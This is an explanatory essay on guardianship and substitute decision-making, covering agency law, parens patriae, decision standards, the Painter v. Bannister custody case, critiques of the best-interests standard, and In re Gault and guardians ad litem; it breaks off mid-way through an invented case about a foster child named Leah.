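# Guardianship, guardians ad litem and substitute decision-making for those who cannot appoint an agent

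## How the law supplies a decision-maker to someone who cannot choose one

Guardianship is a legal arrangement in which one person, the guardian, has the power to make decisions for another who cannot legally make them. The other person may be a child, an adult who has lost the ability to decide through dementia or a brain injury, or an adult who never had it. Lawyers call this ability capacity. It is specific to each decision, so a person may have the capacity to choose lunch but not to sell a house. Older statutes and judgments use "ward" for the person under guardianship, while many newer ones use "protected person".

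Guardians are only one kind of substitute decision-maker. Relatives consent to surgery for unconscious patients, volunteers bring lawsuits in children's names, and trustees manage money for people, and sometimes pets, who will not check the accounts. In nearly all these arrangements, the person represented did not choose the representative or can no longer correct one chosen earlier. Someone else has to choose the representative, decide what the representative should aim for, and notice when things go wrong.

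### What an ordinary principal controls

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes American common law, and courts often follow it. It defines agency as a relationship that begins when a principal "manifests assent" to an agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. Someone selling a flat through an estate agent is roughly this kind of principal. The seller picks the agent, sets a minimum price, asks how the viewings went, pays the commission, and can sack the agent if no buyer turns up. An agent must follow all lawful instructions, and with narrow exceptions the principal can revoke the agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to.

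Under the Restatement's rules, a person (the principal) can act through an agent only if they would have capacity to do the same thing in person, so a four-year-old who owns a flat cannot appoint an agent to sell it. If a principal loses capacity later, the agent's authority ends once the agent knows that the loss is permanent or that a court has found it. The one important exception is a document that Americans call a durable power of attorney. The principal signs it while they still have capacity, and it either keeps the agent's authority in force after they lose capacity or starts that authority then.

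A young child has none of the seller's controls. Parents become the decision-makers by birth or adoption, the general law sets their duties, and they pay the costs themselves. Nobody monitors them routinely, but a child-protection agency steps in if someone reports harm, and a court can then end the parents' rights.

Unlike the child, an adult with advanced dementia was usually once able to choose an agent. If she signed a power of attorney in time, she chose her own agent and perhaps left instructions, but she can no longer supervise that agent by reading bank statements, or dismiss one who is stealing from her. If she signed nothing, a court chooses a guardian, often a relative, and can replace that guardian later. Any fee usually comes out of her own money. The court also monitors the guardian, mostly on paper. In Washington State, for example, the Skagit County Clerk's Office runs a programme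 that helps judges oversee guardians' initial, periodic and final reports.

For an adult who never had capacity, there is no earlier choice to honour. Parents' legal authority normally ends when their child turns eighteen, and parents who want to keep all of it must then apply to a court.

The law treats a pet as property, so the owner chooses the vet, gives the instructions and pays, acting as an owner and not as a representative. Public officials enforce anti-cruelty statutes, which set minimum standards, but nobody supervises the owner's decisions beyond those. The Maine Legislature's *Duties of guardian for adult*, a section of the state's probate code, lists animals with belongings, requiring a guardian to take reasonable care of the protected adult's "personal effects, pets and service or support animals". A donor can also leave money in trust for an animal's upkeep, with a trustee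 to manage it.

### Parens patriae

The courts' authority to appoint guardians descends from parens patriae ("parent of the country"), the English Crown's power and duty to protect people who cannot protect themselves. The Supreme Court of Canada traced this power's history in *E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986), in which a mother asked a court to authorise the sterilisation of her intellectually disabled adult daughter.

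The Crown's care of people of unsound mind is older than any surviving record of how it began. *De Prerogativa Regis*, an instrument of the thirteenth or early fourteenth century, recognised and restricted the power but did not create it. The judges repeated a guess by Henry Theobald, who wrote a treatise on lunacy law in 1924, that Edward I took the task away from feudal lords, who would otherwise have seized the land of any tenant unable to perform his duties. The Crown did not always press its claim. *Idiots, Lunatics and the Royal Prerogative in Early Tudor England* (2005), which draws on legal lectures and on records of actual cases, describes a general recognition that families could often provide for such relatives themselves. ("Idiot" meant a person without understanding from birth and "lunatic" a person who had lost it, so the modern distinction between never having had capacity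 and having lost it is very old.)

Wardship of children began as a property right under feudal land tenure, meant to protect the guardian's interest rather than the child's. From the 1540s to 1660 the Court of Wards and Liveries handled both children and adults. When it closed, the Lord Chancellor took over the care of adults, and the Court of Chancery kept child wardship going by treating it as part of the same protective power. The link with property faded slowly. In an 1827 custody fight Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, explained that the law must "place somewhere the care of individuals who cannot take care of themselves", but added that his court in practice acted only for children who had property, because without it the court had no means of acting. Adults with little money were badly served too. The legal historian Chantal Stebbings describes how rising numbers of mentally ill people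 in the nineteenth century exposed the lack of protection for small estates, and how reformers responded by overhauling the Chancellor's old jurisdiction rather than setting up a bureaucracy. That choice is part of the reason judges, rather than an inspectorate, still oversee most guardians.

In the United States, the power passed to the states. The Supreme Court's *Hawaii v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1972), an antitrust case that briefly traces the doctrine's history, quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's description of the sovereign as "the general guardian of all infants, idiots, and lunatics" ("infants" being anyone under age). Probate courts now do much of this work for American adults, and family or juvenile courts do it for children. In England, according to ICLR's *Parens patriae*, an entry in a law-reporting body's glossary, the Court of Protection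 deals with adults who lack capacity, while the Family Division of the High Court and the Family Court deal with children. The Canadian judges thought that nobody could define the limits of the power in advance, which lets courts respond to situations no legislature foresaw. But they insisted that courts use it for the protected person's benefit, and they refused to authorise Eve's sterilisation.

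Robert Goodin's *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) offers a reason for a state to assign its duty of protection to one named person. Goodin proposed that special duties towards particular people are "distributed general duties", which everyone owes to everyone but which a community assigns to particular agents because the work gets done better that way. If hundreds of bathers on a crowded beach all plunge in to save one drowning swimmer, they obstruct each other and more people drown, so the community appoints a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty comes from the appointment, not from being a strong swimmer. Hospital patients likewise do better when each has their own doctor than when every doctor's time is divided among all of them. It follows that the community may replace an incompetent protector, and that a person whose protector is missing, unwilling or unable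 becomes the "residual responsibility" of all. This explains why a failed guardianship is a public failure as well as a private one. Goodin concedes that assigning a duty to one person can also give bystanders an excuse to do nothing. The paper is about states and their citizens, and its argument applies more easily to a court-appointed stranger than to a mother, since few people would say she has a duty to her own child because assigning it to her is efficient.

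### The types of representative

Names vary from place to place. California, for instance, calls someone who makes personal decisions for an adult a "conservator", while most states say "guardian". The most common American usage is as follows.

| Representative | Who appoints | What they may decide | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | A court, sometimes on a parent's nomination | Personal matters such as care, housing and health, within the court's order | Death, resignation, removal by the court, return of capacity, or a child's coming of age |
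| Conservator | A court | Property and money | As for a guardian, usually after a final account |
| Guardian ad litem | A court | As a rule nothing in the person's daily life; investigates, or speaks for the person's interests, in one case | The end of the case or of the appointment |
| Next friend | Often nobody in advance; a volunteer comes forward and the court may refuse | Steps in one lawsuit | The end of the lawsuit, or the person's becoming able to litigate |
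| Surrogate | The patient beforehand, a statute's list of relatives, or a court | Medical treatment | Return of capacity, death, or a court order |
| Trustee | The donor who sets up the trust; a court can fill a vacancy | The trust's property only | The end of the trust, resignation or removal |

A court can give a guardian every power the law allows (a full or plenary guardianship) or only listed powers (a limited guardianship). Most states have statutes that rank the relatives who can serve as surrogates, and the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023) is the current model for such laws.

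The guardian ad litem causes the most confusion, partly because of the name. "Ad litem" means for the purposes of the legal action only, as Benton County in Washington State explains to applicants for the role, and the state legislature expressly excludes guardians ad litem from its definition of "guardian". In adult cases, they often investigate for the judge and also argue for what would be good for the person. The *2017 legislative summary*, a review of new state guardianship laws, contrasts these two jobs with that of a lawyer, who represents what the person says they want. Since 2022, Washington has called its investigators in adult guardianship cases "court visitors".

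A next friend has the weakest credentials of anyone in the table, since even a stranger may claim to speak for someone, so courts check the claim. In *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), one death-row prisoner tried to appeal on behalf of another, Ronald Simmons, who had decided not to appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the attempt because a next friend must show that the real party cannot litigate, and Simmons could. The opinion also requires a next friend to be truly dedicated to the person's best interests, and mentions a suggestion that the two should have a significant relationship.

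That last condition is now in dispute for foster children in North Carolina. A federal district court required a significant relationship, and the *Bolch v. Stein Amicus Brief* (2026), which child advocates filed in the appeal that July, argues that the foster system destroys the relationships the test requires. One plaintiff, 16-year-old Alice B., has had no legal parents for over six years and has moved eighteen times. Three siblings had grandparents who wanted to adopt them, and the district court cited the grandparents as a reason to doubt the stranger acting for the children. According to the brief, the child-welfare agency had cut the grandparents' contact to one 15-minute call a month because it "didn't want the children to become more attached". These are one side's allegations. The test has a decent purpose, which is to stop outsiders from using a child's name to pursue their own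 causes, but it works badly for a child who has nobody close.

### Loyalty and care

Agents and guardians are both fiduciaries, people the law requires to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of loyalty forbids an agent to use the principal's property for personal ends, to use the position to get benefits from third parties, or to represent the other side in a dealing with the principal. The duty of care requires competence and effort. In Maine, a guardian must use "reasonable care, diligence and prudence". This includes visiting often enough to know the adult's abilities and needs, checking the quality of services, saving surplus money, and telling the court immediately if the adult becomes able to exercise rights the court had removed.

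Agency and guardianship differ in the roles of consent and instructions. An agent may do something otherwise disloyal, such as buying the principal's car, if the principal agrees after hearing all the material facts. A protected person usually cannot give that agreement, so only a court can approve the transaction. An agent must also obey lawful instructions, which largely define what loyalty requires day to day. A guardian has no general duty to obey the protected person. *Is My Judgment in Your Best Interest?*, a Florida Bar Journal article on guardians' decisions, asks whether a loyal guardian must follow the person's desires even when they are unwise or harmful. The Revised Code of Washington's *Duties of guardian for adult* (2019) bars guardians from substituting their own moral or religious values for the protected person's.

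### Three standards and one decision

The Florida article lists at least seven standards a guardian could conceivably use, including what is best for society and what the judge personally thinks best. Guardianship law mostly uses two of them, and a third standard matters mainly to lawyers.

- **Best interests** asks what would be best for the person. The Maryland Judiciary's *Guardian Decision-Making Standards*, a guide for new guardians, describes it as weighing the benefits of each option against its burdens.
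- **Substituted judgment** asks what the person would have chosen if able. The guardian reconstructs that choice from past statements, habits and values.
- **Expressed wishes** are what the person says they want now, whether or not it is good for them. Under a 2017 model law, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *New uniform law expands protections in adult guardianship proceedings* (2017), a lawyer whom the court appoints for someone facing guardianship must argue for these.

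In an invented case, Margaret is an 83-year-old widow with advanced dementia who has fallen four times this winter. For twenty years she told everyone that she would never live with her daughter and would spend her last dollar to stay in her own house. A live-in carer would use up her savings in about two years. A good nursing home with staff awake all night has a place for her. Her daughter has offered her spare room, and Margaret, who no longer remembers her old resolve, asks every day to move in.

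Under the best-interests standard, as most doctors would probably apply it, Margaret would move to the nursing home. Under substituted judgment, she would stay at home with the carer. Her expressed wish is to live in her daughter's spare room.

What a real guardian should do depends on the state. In Maine the guardian starts with substituted judgment and moves to best interests only if Margaret's likely choice is unknowable or would "unreasonably harm or endanger" her welfare or finances. The guardian should therefore choose the carer, unless running out of money in two years counts as unreasonable harm, which the statute leaves the guardian to decide. The guardian must also consider "prior or current" preferences when working out what Margaret would choose, so her daughter's spare room remains a possibility. In Florida, when the Bar Journal article appeared, at least one appeal court had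 apparently treated a change of residence as a best-interests question. Under a separate state rule, professional guardians had to follow the person's known preferences unless this would cause "significant impairment" to health. Margaret might therefore have gone to the nursing home with her nephew as guardian but stayed in her house with a professional, although the article argued that the statutes should prevail where the rule conflicted with them.

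Now suppose that Margaret had never had capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual legal view that substituted judgment would then have no earlier judgment to reconstruct, leaving only the best interests standard. The entry itself takes a slightly softer position, since someone who could never weigh up a medical decision may still love painting or a particular sister. A careful guardian will build the decision around those attachments, so best interests comes to closely resemble substituted judgment. An infant, or an adult with very severe brain damage, may have no such attachments. The guardian or judge must then rely on a general idea of a good life, which may be mostly their own.

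## Painter v. Bannister and the best interests of the child

The same difficulty arises with healthy children when two households offer good but quite different lives. Judges nearly everywhere settle such disputes by the best-interests standard, which is one of the core principles of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. But Buss (2025) points out in *How Do We Decide What Is in Children's Best Interests?* that many of the values in that treaty conflict. *Painter v. Bannister*, an Iowa case from 1966, became the standard example of the problem.

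### Two homes for Mark Painter

In December 1962 a car accident killed Mark Painter's mother and younger sister. After other arrangements failed, his father, Harold Painter, asked Mark's maternal grandparents, Dwight and Margaret Bannister, to look after the boy for a while. They took Mark, who was five, to their farm home near Ames, Iowa, in July 1963. Painter remarried in November 1964 and asked for his son back, but the Bannisters refused. He sued in June 1965 as Mark's next friend, so the person representing the boy in court was also one of the parties seeking custody of him. The trial judge ruled for the father. The Iowa Supreme Court reversed in February 1966, when Mark was seven.

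In *Painter v. Bannister*, Stuart (1966) wrote for the court that neither side had shown the other to be unfit. The Bannisters were college graduates in their sixties with a roomy, well-kept house. Dwight Bannister had served on the school board and taught Sunday school. Harold Painter had flunked out of high school, earned his diploma after a spell in the navy, and changed jobs seven times in ten years. He wanted to be a freelance writer and photographer but earned almost nothing from it. He had turned down a well-paid newspaper job in Portland, resolving to continue "sink, swim or starve". His house in California had a yard full of weeds and wild oats, and he left the outside unpainted because he liked the wood. The judges also recorded his interest in Zen Buddhism, his support for the American Civil Liberties Union, and the sport shirt and sweater he wore to his wife's funeral.

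The judges insisted that none of this was criticism, and that they had no business awarding custody by choosing between two normal ways of life. They then predicted that life with Painter would be "unstable, unconventional, arty, Bohemian, and probably intellectually stimulating". They said they would "unhesitatingly" have picked the Bannisters if the only issue had been which household was more suitable, because they thought security mattered more to a child's development than stimulation. That is hard to distinguish from choosing between two ways of life, and TIME magazine described the court as "seizing the prerogative it said it did not have". Some of the judges' evidence, though, was about more than taste. Painter had spent all of his wife's estate of about $4,300, most of it a gift from her parents, which she had hoped would pay for the children's education.

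Iowa's statutory presumption for parents favoured the father, as did his wife's will, which named him as guardian, and the age of the Bannisters, who would be over seventy by the time Mark finished high school. The court decided against him mainly because of the testimony of Glenn Hawks, a child psychologist at Iowa State University who had spent about 25 hours gathering information on Mark and the Bannisters. Hawks concluded that Mark now saw Mr Bannister as his father figure, and that the chances were "very high" that Mark would "go wrong" if he returned to his father. He based this prediction on adoption studies in which most children with an unstable history who changed homes between six and eight did badly.

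Hawks had not investigated the father's home. When challenged on this, he answered that the move itself was the danger, even if Painter were "a paragon of virtue". That position is coherent and would have been a better basis for the judgment than the unpainted house. But whether a child recovers from a move surely depends partly on who cares for the child afterwards, and Hawks could not know how well Painter would do that. The trial judge, who had watched Hawks testify, discounted his evidence because of "exaggerated statements" and his attitude on the stand. The Supreme Court had only the transcript, but treated him as an eminent expert.

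The Bannisters also benefited from the passage of time. The court accepted that Painter had never meant to give Mark up, and that a widower should be able to ask relatives for help without losing his child. But the attachment that decided the case grew partly while the Bannisters were refusing to return Mark, and then while he stayed with them under a court order pending the appeal.

Mark was back with his father within a few years of the ruling. Painter had failed to get the U.S. Supreme Court to hear an appeal and had written a book, *Mark, I Love You*. According to TIME's *Belated Homecoming*, the grandparents later let Mark visit his father near Santa Cruz, and Painter sued in California to keep him. Mark, by then ten, had told him "I want to stay in California." The Bannisters agreed not to contest the suit if a minister they sent found the boy happy. The minister did, and a judge let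 Mark stay. This doesn't prove that the Iowa court was wrong in 1966, since a ten-year-old may manage a move that would have hurt him at seven, and Hawks had testified that Mark could adapt more easily later.

### Custody as a decision problem

Robert Mnookin, a law professor, made the classic statement of the general complaint in *Child-Custody Adjudication* (1975) and revisited it in *Child Custody Revisited* (2014). He treated the judge as someone making a rational choice under uncertainty. The judge should list the possible outcomes of each placement, estimate the probability of each outcome, and assign it a value from the child's point of view. The expected value of a placement is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability, and the child should go to the placement with the highest expected value.

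The figures below are invented for Mark, on a scale where 0 is a terrible childhood and 100 an ideal one.

| Placement | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Bannisters | 80% chance of a settled childhood, worth 70 | 20% chance that age or illness ends the arrangement, worth 30 | 62 |
| With his father | 60% chance that he settles and flourishes, worth 85 | 40% chance that he never settles, worth 20 | 59 |

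The Bannisters win, 62 to 59. But if the chance of Mark settling with his father is 65% instead of 60%, the father's total rises to 62.25 and Mark goes to California. He also goes to California if the probabilities stay the same but a different judge, who thinks less highly of a conventional Iowa upbringing, values the settled childhood at 65 instead of 70, because the Bannisters' total then falls to 58. No one could credibly claim that the evidence is precise enough to distinguish 60% from 65%, or that the law gives a judge grounds to choose between 65 and 70.

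Hawks in effect supplied one of the probabilities. If the chance of Mark settling with his father was only 30%, that placement is worth 39.5 and the case is no longer close. The judges supplied the values when they ranked security above stimulation. Mnookin argued that judges usually have no sound basis for estimating the probabilities or choosing the values. Psychologists did not agree on which of many theories of human behaviour was correct, and none of the theories allowed confident predictions about a particular child. Society also had no consensus about what is best for children. Schneider (1991) illustrates the problem of choosing values in *Discretion, Rules, and Law*: a judge needs to know whether to look to the long or the short term, and whether to prefer happiness to virtue.

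The argument does not apply to every case. People who disagree about the best childhood mostly agree about very bad ones, so if one placement carries a substantial risk of serious harm soon and the other doesn't, the judge can decide without a long-range forecast. Mnookin defined easy cases narrowly, as those in which only one claimant both knows the child well and poses no danger. If Hawks was right that Mark barely knew what it meant for Painter to be his father, even Mark's case might look easy, although the judges plainly did not find it easy.

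Nearly forty years later, Mnookin thought neither gap had narrowed, and reported that none of the scholars contributing to a symposium on the article disputed them. He added that he had never supposed judges actually did the arithmetic. He worried that such a vague standard invites them to rely on gut feeling, and cited an Iowa appeal court that had acknowledged as much in 2010. He also stressed that judges decide few cases. When he and the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby studied 933 California divorces, they found that a judge had decided custody in fourteen. The other parents settled, but they bargained knowing roughly what a court might do. Under a vague standard, a parent afraid of losing the child may give up money to avoid the risk.

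### What happens to children at the margin of removal

Mnookin's point about prediction is difficult to test directly because nobody assigns children to divorced parents at random. Foster care offers a partial test. Child-protection agencies often assign investigators by rotation, and some investigators are much quicker than others to recommend removing a child, so whether a child is removed can depend on whose turn it was. Comparing families assigned strict investigators with families assigned lenient ones shows how removal affects children in the hard cases, where investigators would disagree.

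Joseph Doyle used this method on Illinois records in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (2007). Children at the margin tended to do better if they stayed at home, with less juvenile delinquency, fewer teenage births and higher earnings, and the advantage was clearest for older children. Doyle advised caution because the estimated effects were so large. Max Gross and Jason Baron applied essentially the same design to Michigan in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (2022) and found the opposite. Removal made children safer and improved their school attendance and mathematics scores. Most of the gains appeared after the children had left foster care, when most were back with their birth parents, and Gross and Baron suspected that the parents had improved in the meantime.

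The two results can both be true. They come from different states and periods, and Doyle followed children into early adulthood while Gross and Baron looked mainly at the school years. Foster care may also have been better in one place. Even so, the results weaken the hope that better data will make the best-interests standard workable. The two studies use about the strongest designs available and examine a starker choice than the one between two decent homes, yet they disagree on whether removal helps or hurts on average. A judge has to forecast the outcome for one child, which is harder still. Neither study can settle how to weigh a better mathematics score against a year away from one's mother.

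Mnookin proposed that courts in these cases stop weighing interests so finely. Under his test, a court would remove a child only if the child faced an immediate and substantial danger to health and the state had no reasonable way, acceptable to the parents, of protecting the child at home. By 2014 no state had adopted a test that strict. The Michigan results also make the proposal less obviously right than it must have seemed in 1975, since a strict test would leave at home some children whom temporary removal would help.

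### Lists, caretakers and coins

The most common repair is a list of factors. The Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act, a model statute that Schneider uses as his main example, directs courts to consider all relevant factors, including the wishes of the parents and the child, the child's important relationships, the child's adjustment to home, school and community, and everyone's mental and physical health. For Mark, adjustment to home and school favoured the Bannisters, while his mother's will favoured his father. A judge using the list would consider both, but the list doesn't assign them weights.

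Scott and Emery (2014), in *Gender Politics and Child Custody*, argue that the lack of weights for the statutory factors is not the deepest problem. Much of family life happens in private, and divorcing parents have good reason to describe it selectively. The statutes emphasize qualities, such as the closeness of a bond, that an outsider can hardly verify. Even a judge who verified that the mother had the closer bond and the father the steadier temperament would have no common scale for comparing the two. Courts often turn to psychologists for help, but Scott, a law professor, and Emery, a psychologist, contend that psychologists are no better than judges at this comparison and that their testimony mostly hides the guesswork. Hawks is a fair illustration, although he erred more by overreaching on one prediction than by failing to weigh unlike things.

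Two alternative rules would replace the best-interests inquiry with a question about how the parents divided childcare in the past. Under the older primary-caretaker rule, which West Virginia's highest court adopted in 1981, custody goes to the parent who did more of the child-rearing. Under the approximation rule, which Scott proposed in 1992 and the American Law Institute endorsed in 2002, the parents divide the child's time after separation roughly as they divided the care before it. American mothers spent about 13.5 hours a week on childcare in 2011 and fathers 7.3, according to survey figures that Mnookin quotes. A couple who matched those averages would divide the child's time about 65 to 35 under approximation, while the primary-caretaker rule would give the mother custody.

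Approximation is attractive because courts can establish who took the child to the dentist more easily than who loves the child better. Past care is also a reasonable guide to which parent has the skills and the bond with the child. Mnookin would vote for approximation if he were a legislator. Fathers' groups oppose it as a disguised preference for mothers, and it would usually favour mothers given how parents now divide care. Some feminists are also uneasy because the rule builds on a division of labour they want to end. Minnesota's supreme court adopted a primary-caretaker preference in 1985, and the legislature abolished it four years later.

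A more practical objection concerns mentally ill or addicted parents. An editorial in a psychology journal, *A Cogent Case for a New Child Custody Standard*, broadly welcomed approximation but objected to the proposal's rule that such a parent be disqualified only if the problem was bad enough to justify taking a child from a couple who were still together. The editorial notes that a child removed from an intact family faces foster care, while a child of divorce can go to the other parent. The threshold for the second move should surely be lower. But letting judges compare the parents' fitness brings back some of the old inquiry. Approximation would not have done much for Mark either, because it is designed for two parents, and he had been cared for by his parents for five years and his grandparents for two and a half.

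Jon Elster, a political scientist and philosopher, went further and proposed a lottery, an idea Karl O. Moene had suggested during a discussion of custody legislation at a seminar in Oslo. In *Taming Chance*, Elster (1987) first sets aside cases in which neglect, abuse or psychiatric disorder makes one parent clearly unfit. In most other cases, he argues, nobody can establish which home would be better, and that alone is a reason to toss a coin. His stronger argument applies even if a judge could tell. He argues that finding out takes a long fight, which makes the parents more hostile, and that their hostility is more certain to harm the child than the wrong home would be.

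The invented figures for Mark show when Elster's argument holds. If the placements are worth 62 and 59, a coin toss gives 60.5 on average, so even an infallible judge improves on the coin by only 1.5 points. If the trial makes Mark miserable enough to lose more than that, he is better off with the coin. But under Hawks's pessimistic forecast, the placements are worth 62 and 39.5, and an infallible judge gains 11.25 points. So Elster's argument holds only if the difference between fit homes is small as well as hard to see, and a difference that judges can't measure may still be large.

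Critics called the proposal callous and an evasion of responsibility. Elster had anticipated that sort of reaction, suggesting that "rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason", and he is probably partly right. A more practical problem is that a coin toss would give every fit parent an even chance of custody, including one who has barely met the child and mainly wants to frighten the other into accepting less money. Elster's argument about litigation costs supports any quick rule, and one based on past care would give such a parent less bargaining power.

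### Presumptions in Kentucky and England

A presumption is less rigid because it decides the outcome unless someone shows a good reason to depart from it. Fathers' groups have campaigned since the 1970s for a presumption of shared physical custody, and Scott and Emery describe the long deadlock that followed. Women's organisations and domestic-violence groups opposed the bills, often joined by judges' and lawyers' associations, and legislators who did not want to offend either side kept the best-interests standard.

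Under a 2018 law, Kentucky courts presume that joint custody and equal parenting time are best for the child. A parent who wants a different arrangement must show by a preponderance of the evidence that equal time would not be best for the child. The presumption doesn't apply where a court has made a domestic-violence order against a parent. A judge who rejects equal time must still give each parent as much time as the child's welfare allows. Arkansas, West Virginia and Florida later passed similar laws.

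Mnookin has opposed such presumptions since the 1970s because equal time requires constant cooperation, and parents who reach a courtroom are disproportionately those who can't cooperate. He and Lewis Kornhauser compared imposing it to carrying out Solomon's threat to cut the child in half. Equal time can work well for couples who choose it, and Mnookin would not stop them. In Australia, where a 2006 law encouraged shared care, researchers found that judges ordered equal time in only about 3% of litigated cases in the most recent period studied. Couples who adopted it tended to be cooperative, middle-class parents of primary-school children. The success of shared care among such families is therefore weak evidence for imposing it on others.

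England has a much weaker presumption and has moved to abandon it. Since 2014 the Children Act has required courts to presume that a parent's involvement in a child's life will further the child's welfare, unless the contrary is shown. The presumption applies only to parents who can be involved without putting the child at risk of harm. Involvement may be indirect, such as through letters, and the Act does not specify how the child's time should be divided. An expert panel reported in 2020 that the presumption nevertheless reinforced a culture in which courts favoured contact and played down abuse. In October 2025 the government announced that it would repeal the presumption, and it included the repeal in the Courts and Tribunals Bill. Judges will continue to apply the presumption until a repeal comes into force. They would then decide on the child's welfare using a statutory checklist, which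 is close to the open standard that Kentucky's legislators wanted to escape.

Each reform addresses a real problem. A Kentucky father no longer has to persuade a judge that he matters to his child, and an English mother who fears her former husband would no longer start with a presumption against her. But in both places the hardest question is whether an allegation of abuse is true, and a presumption only determines which parent loses when the court cannot tell.

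### The case for discretion

Schneider defends discretion without claiming that judges predict well. Family law deals with people at their most idiosyncratic, and any rule simple enough to apply automatically will give some children a result that nobody involved thinks is right. Lawmakers in other parts of family law have repeatedly tried to replace discretion with rules and then reintroduced it. Schneider also thinks judges have less freedom than the critics suppose. He wants courts and legislatures to write rules for cases that fall into recognisable patterns and leave the rest to judges' discretion.

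The three rules Mnookin himself proposed in 1975 for private disputes would also have made the outcome depend on Hawks's testimony. Under them, a court would first reject anyone who would endanger the child. It would then prefer a "psychological parent", someone the child experiences as a parent, over anyone who is not one. After that, it would prefer biological parents to other people. The second rule would give Mark to the Bannisters if Hawks was right about the father figure. If Harold Painter was still a psychological parent too, the third rule would give Mark to him.

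The third rule had a different problem. Two women might plan a child together and raise the child from birth, though only one is the biological mother and the other never adopts. If they separate, the rule favours the biological mother, however they shared the care. Mnookin conceded in 2014 that he "did not have a case like this in mind" and doubted that any broadly shared value supported the result. A judge with discretion could have treated the two women as equals without new legislation.

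Scott and Emery accept that families vary and that an all-knowing judge would do better without rules. But they argue that discretion helps only if the judge can find out how a particular family differs from others, and that a bitter custody trial is a poor way to do so. This seems right for the ordinary dispute between two fit parents, where the relevant facts are private and the witnesses are angry. It is less convincing for the two mothers, since any court could quickly verify the fact that makes their case unusual.

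## In re Gault and the two kinds of court representative for children

Nobody at the *Painter* trial spoke for Mark alone. Many American children now have their own representative in court, but states disagree about whether that should be a lawyer who argues for what the child wants or a guardian ad litem who argues for what would be good for the child. The argument for a lawyer draws heavily on *In re Gault*, the case of a fifteen-year-old in Arizona whom a judge locked up, supposedly for his own good.

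### Gerald Gault's hearings

In June 1964 the sheriff of Gila County took Gerald Gault into custody after a neighbour, Mrs Cook, complained of a lewd telephone call. The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Gault* (1967) recounts what followed. Gerald's parents were at work and nobody left word for them. That evening his mother learned where he was, after his older brother went looking for him. The next day a probation officer named Flagg filed a petition that called Gerald a delinquent without saying what he had done, and did not show it to the family. The judge questioned Gerald in chambers. Nobody testified under oath or kept a record, so the participants later disagreed about what he had said. His mother remembered him saying that he only dialled the number and passed the phone to a friend, while the judge remembered him admitting to one of the remarks.

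At a second hearing six days later, Mrs Gault asked for Mrs Cook to attend and identify which boy had done the talking. The judge said Mrs Cook "didn't have to be present". He then committed Gerald to the State Industrial School until the age of 21, which meant up to six years. The maximum penalty for an adult was a $50 fine or two months in jail. The judge later said he had also considered Gerald "habitually involved in immoral matters". His evidence was some silly phone calls and a two-year-old report of a stolen baseball glove, which had never led to a hearing because there was too little evidence.

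The reformers who designed this system meant well. From 1899, when Illinois passed its juvenile court statute, they wanted judges to ask how to save a child from "a downward career" rather than whether the child was guilty. They borrowed parens patriae from the Court of Chancery and added their own argument that a child has a right "not to liberty but to custody". On this view, a state that takes over from failing parents deprives the child of nothing, so the child needs no procedural protection. Justice Abe Fortas, who wrote the Gault opinion, called the meaning of parens patriae "murky" and found no trace of it in the history of criminal law. He wrote that "the condition of being a boy does not justify a kangaroo court", because an industrial school confines a boy whatever it is called.

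Arizona's judges had thought that Gerald's parents and the probation officer, Flagg, could look after his interests. A state statute required probation officers to represent children in court, but the same officers made arrests, filed the petitions and testified against the child. Flagg also ran the detention home. The justices held that neither he nor the judge could act as Gerald's counsel. A lawyer could have insisted on hearing from Mrs Cook. A lawyer could also have argued that the statute against vulgar language "in the presence or hearing" of a woman might not cover a telephone call, a point that troubled even the judge. The Court ruled that a child who may lose his liberty for delinquency has a right to a lawyer, at public expense if the family cannot pay. It also required proper notice of the charges, a chance to cross-examine witnesses and protection against self-incrimination.

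Fortas's footnotes suggest that the right to a lawyer does little if families have to claim it. In the District of Columbia, where courts told families they could have a lawyer, 85 to 90 percent signed a waiver. In New York, where lawyers appeared for most children, judges dismissed 2,242 of 10,755 boys' cases in one year for lack of proof. Judges would have dismissed some of those cases even without a lawyer present, but Gerald had no lawyer, and his judge required little proof.

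### What a guardian ad litem does

*Gault* did not cover abused and neglected children. Congress addressed their representation in the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act of 1974, which requires a state that wants federal child-abuse grants to provide a guardian ad litem for the child in every abuse or neglect case that reaches a court. The guardian may be a lawyer, a trained volunteer or both. Most of the volunteers belong to Court Appointed Special Advocate (CASA) programmes, which began in Seattle in 1977. According to Congress in the U.S. Code's *§ 20321. Findings*, CASA volunteers represented 288,000 children in 2003, more than half of those in foster care because of abuse or neglect.

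The work starts with a court order, usually made early in the case, which typically lets the guardian read school, medical and child-protection records. The guardian visits the child's placement and, if possible, the home the child came from, then interviews the child, the parents, the foster carers, teachers and the caseworker. The guardian compares their accounts, because a caseworker who has visited twice may know less than a teacher who sees the child every day. Before an important hearing, the guardian writes a report for the judge and the parties. It sets out the facts, normally includes the child's wishes, and recommends where the child should live and what help the family needs. A volunteer guardian may then testify and answer questions about the report. A lawyer serving as guardian more often presents the case through other witnesses, because professional rules generally stop lawyers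 from being both advocate and witness in the same trial.

Federal enforcement is weak. A state qualifies for the grants when its governor provides a certification, according to National CASA/GAL, the volunteer programmes' association. Inspectors from the federal health department reported in HHS OIG's *ACF Cannot Ensure That All Child Victims of Abuse and Neglect Have Court Representation* that some states may not be appointing a representative for every child. Officials at the agency that pays the grants told the inspectors that the Act gives it no authority to verify the states' assurances.

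### Leah's secret

An expressed-wishes attorney owes a child roughly the same duties as any lawyer owes an adult client. The attorney keeps the child's information confidential, represents nobody whose interests conflict with the child's, and advises the child frankly. The attorney then argues for what the child decides, and can file motions, call witnesses and appeal.

In an invented case, a child-protection agency placed twelve-year-old Leah in foster care four months ago because her mother, who drinks, kept leaving her alone overnight with little to eat. Leah wants to go home, and a judge will decide next week whether she can. Her mother says she has stopped drinking, but Leah confides to her representative that during last Saturday's unsupervised visit her mother was drunk by noon and slept until evening.

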